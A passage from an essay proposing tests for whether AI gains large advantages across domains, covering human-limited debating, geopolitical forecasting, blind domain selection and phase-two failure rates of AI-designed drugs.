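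A result between the two thresholds would support neither side. The debating test is useful because it holds AI to human speed and length, which removes its main advantage. Under those limits AI now only ties with the debaters, so it would have to choose better words to gain a clear lead. A similar test in geopolitical forecasting, where AI has only recently matched the best human forecasters, would be whether it pulls far ahead of a team of professionals on new questions.

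One failure wouldn't refute either side. Someone who expects high returns in most domains can accept a firm limit on weather forecasts, and someone who expects low ones can accept that one browser was full of flaws. But a claim about "almost all" domains should hold up under a longer list of tests, drawn up by people who don't know which domains will turn out to be rich, so that neither side can choose the domains that suit it.

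The drug forecast will take longest to settle, because trials and approval often last ten years. Phase-two trials, which first test whether a drug works in a larger group of patients, would give an earlier answer. About seven in ten drugs fail to get past that stage, so a clear fall in the failure rate of AI-designed drugs would be visible well before most of them reached a regulator.
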